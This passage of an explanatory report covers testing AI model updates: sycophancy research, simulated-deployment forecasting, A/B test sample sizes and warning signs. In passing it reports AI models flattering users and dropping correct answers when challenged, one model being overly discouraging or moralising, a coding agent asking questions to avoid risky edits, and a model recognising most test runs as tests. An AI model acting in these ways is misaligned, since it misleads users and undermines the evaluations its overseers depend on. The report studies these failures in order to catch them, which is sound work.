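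Almost any assistant may need these tests. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of models from five families. Models seldom dropped an answer because the user objected before the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, but every version did so afterwards. When the objection named an alternative answer, most of these trained models gave up answers they were confident in as often as answers they were unsure of, so a model's confidence in the correct deadline offers little protection.

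The scores depend on how the test is worded. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites one experiment in which asking "are you sure?" changed 46% of models' answers, and another in which scores changed substantially when users phrased their claim as a question instead of an assertion. It also reports a concern that the AI judges in these tests usually aren't checked against people's own views of what is sycophantic. A developer should therefore give both versions the same prompts, with several wordings of each, and have people grade a sample of the answers.

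OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a sycophancy score of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for its successor, gpt-5-main (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common with gpt-5-main among free users and 75% less common among paying users. But OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so these results may overstate the improvement if the same grader produced them.

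Reducing flattery can also go too far. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 was much less sycophantic than its predecessor but slightly more prone to "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Tests should therefore include cases where the user is right or the plan deserves encouragement.

### Replaying real conversations

Fixed tests cover only the faults that developers think of. OpenAI now also replays recent conversations with a new model before releasing it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The researchers take a random sample of users' messages, each with the conversation before it, and have the new model write the next answer. Another model labels any misbehaviour, and the researchers use its frequency to forecast how often the new model will misbehave after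 release. They later check the forecast by applying the same labels to real conversations with the released model.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) tested whether simulated deployment could forecast 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4, using about 700,000 conversations from the second and third weeks after release. The researchers froze their forecasts before seeing these results, though the model was already in use. They also made retrospective forecasts for earlier models. When the true rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5.

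For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. The method predicted that 10.6 answers in 100,000 would encourage unhealthy emotional reliance, but the real figure was 32.1. The 20 tracked categories do not include sycophancy, and emotional reliance is one of the closest to the harm from the GPT-4o update.

Replaying conversations has an advantage over written tests because models are less likely to recognise that they are being tested. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classified at least 98.9% of traditional test runs as tests, compared with about 5% of both real and replayed conversations. But a replay covers only the model's next answer, so it can't show how a user would respond over the following days. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a partial remedy, in which simulated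 users hold long conversations about subjects such as self-harm and emotional reliance, and graders check every answer.

Agents that change records need a different kind of test. *Screen Before You Serve*, a 2026 paper on customer-service agents, replaced the tools that alter customers' records with simulated ones. The researchers could run 100 simulated conversations in under ten minutes, and they found failed tool calls before customers encountered them. The simulation did not test delays, lasting changes to records or side effects in the real systems, so the agents still needed a live trial.

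Williams, Sheahan and colleagues also found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more while a release was in use than from one release to the next. Changes to system prompts may explain some of this. A company that compares this month's complaints with last month's could therefore blame an update for a difference caused by a change in what users were asking. An A/B test avoids this problem by running both versions at the same time.

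### How large an A/B test has to be

For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, such as a thumbs-up, a common approximation is

messages per version = 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

where p is the current rate and d is the smallest change worth detecting. The 16 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a change of that size (its power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no change. It comes from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², which is 15.7.

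If 0.1% of messages get a reaction, p is 0.001. A 10% relative rise takes the rate to 0.11%, so d is 0.0001, and detecting it takes about 1.6 million messages per version. Detecting a 28% rise takes about 200,000 per version, or 230,000 with a more exact formula. A test with a million messages per version, about the size of Meta's trial of hearts, would miss a 10% rise about 40% of the time.

These figures assume independent messages, but some people react far more often than others, so the earlier correction for correlated teachers applies here too. If each user sends m messages and the reactions of the same user have a correlation of ρ, the company has to multiply the number of messages by

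1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 20 messages per user and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95. The test for a 10% rise then needs about 3.1 million messages per version, from roughly 156,000 people. If each user reacted either to everything or to nothing, the test would need 32 million messages per version. The number rises further if a few users send far more messages than the rest. The company should assign each person to one version and calculate the margin of error from differences between people.

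Effects on small groups are much harder to detect. If a test needs 156,000 people per version from a group that makes up 2% of users, it needs 7.8 million users per version. Checking the results repeatedly also raises the chance of a false alarm, from 5% to about 14% if the company checks at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result. Rollback rules that run continuously therefore need stricter limits.

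### Warning signs

Some patterns should make a developer read the conversations before releasing an update more widely.

| Sign | What it suggests | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reactions rise while task success is flat | The agent pleases people without helping them more | Whether the newly popular answers are correct |
| Answers grow more alike | Training has favoured a phrase or format that the reward overrates | Several answers to the same prompt, and the most common phrases |
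| Refusals or clarifying questions suddenly become more or less common | The agent avoids hard tasks, or guesses when it should ask | Tasks that the old version completed |
| Gains come from a few accounts | A few heavy users or a coordinated group produced the result | The result when each account counts once |

None of these signs proves that the update is bad. For example, OpenAI found that GPT-5.4 asked health users for more information much less often than GPT-5.2 did. Asking less helped when the user had already said enough but hurt when something important might be missing. A total count of clarifying questions could not have separated these cases. At Cursor, a drop in attempted edits revealed that the coding agent was asking questions to avoid risk.

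Longer answers can also score higher because they have more chances to include what a grader is looking for. OpenAI now adjusts its health scores for length. On a test of work for clinicians, GPT-5.5 Instant beat GPT-5.3 Instant by 6.9 points before the adjustment and 5.5 after, so length accounted for about a fifth of the apparent gain.

Simulated and live tests sometimes disagree. GPT-5.5 Instant did slightly worse on simulated conversations about emotional reliance, though the difference was not statistically significant. Live experiments showed no increase in bad answers. OpenAI released the model and said it would keep monitoring it and investigate why the results differed. That is reasonable when the difference is small and the company can still withdraw the update.

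### What the tests miss

Many harms take longer to appear than an A/B test lasts. A person may gradually stop checking the assistant's answers, or come to rely on it for decisions she used to discuss with friends. Her ratings may stay high throughout. Return visits don't show whether the assistant is helping her, because people also come back when they have become dependent on it.

A company can look for slow changes by keeping a random group of users on the old version for several months and comparing them with everyone else. Detecting a rise from 50% to 51% in the share of users who are still active takes about 40,000 people per version. The company should also measure something closer to the users' interests, such as how well they do a task without the assistant. If both groups have already used similar chatbots for years, the comparison won't show any change that happened earlier. Keeping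 people on an old version is hard to justify once the company knows the new one is safer.

The company may never learn of other outcomes, however long it waits. If the assistant mistakenly tells the tenant that her landlord has 30 days to return her deposit instead of 14, she may wait another two weeks and never learn that he was late. The company could ask a random sample of tenants what happened, but many won't reply. Suppose it contacts 1,000, and 160 of the 200 who answer got their deposits back. That is 80% of those who replied, but the rate for the whole sample could be anywhere from 16% to 96%, depending on what happened to the other 800.
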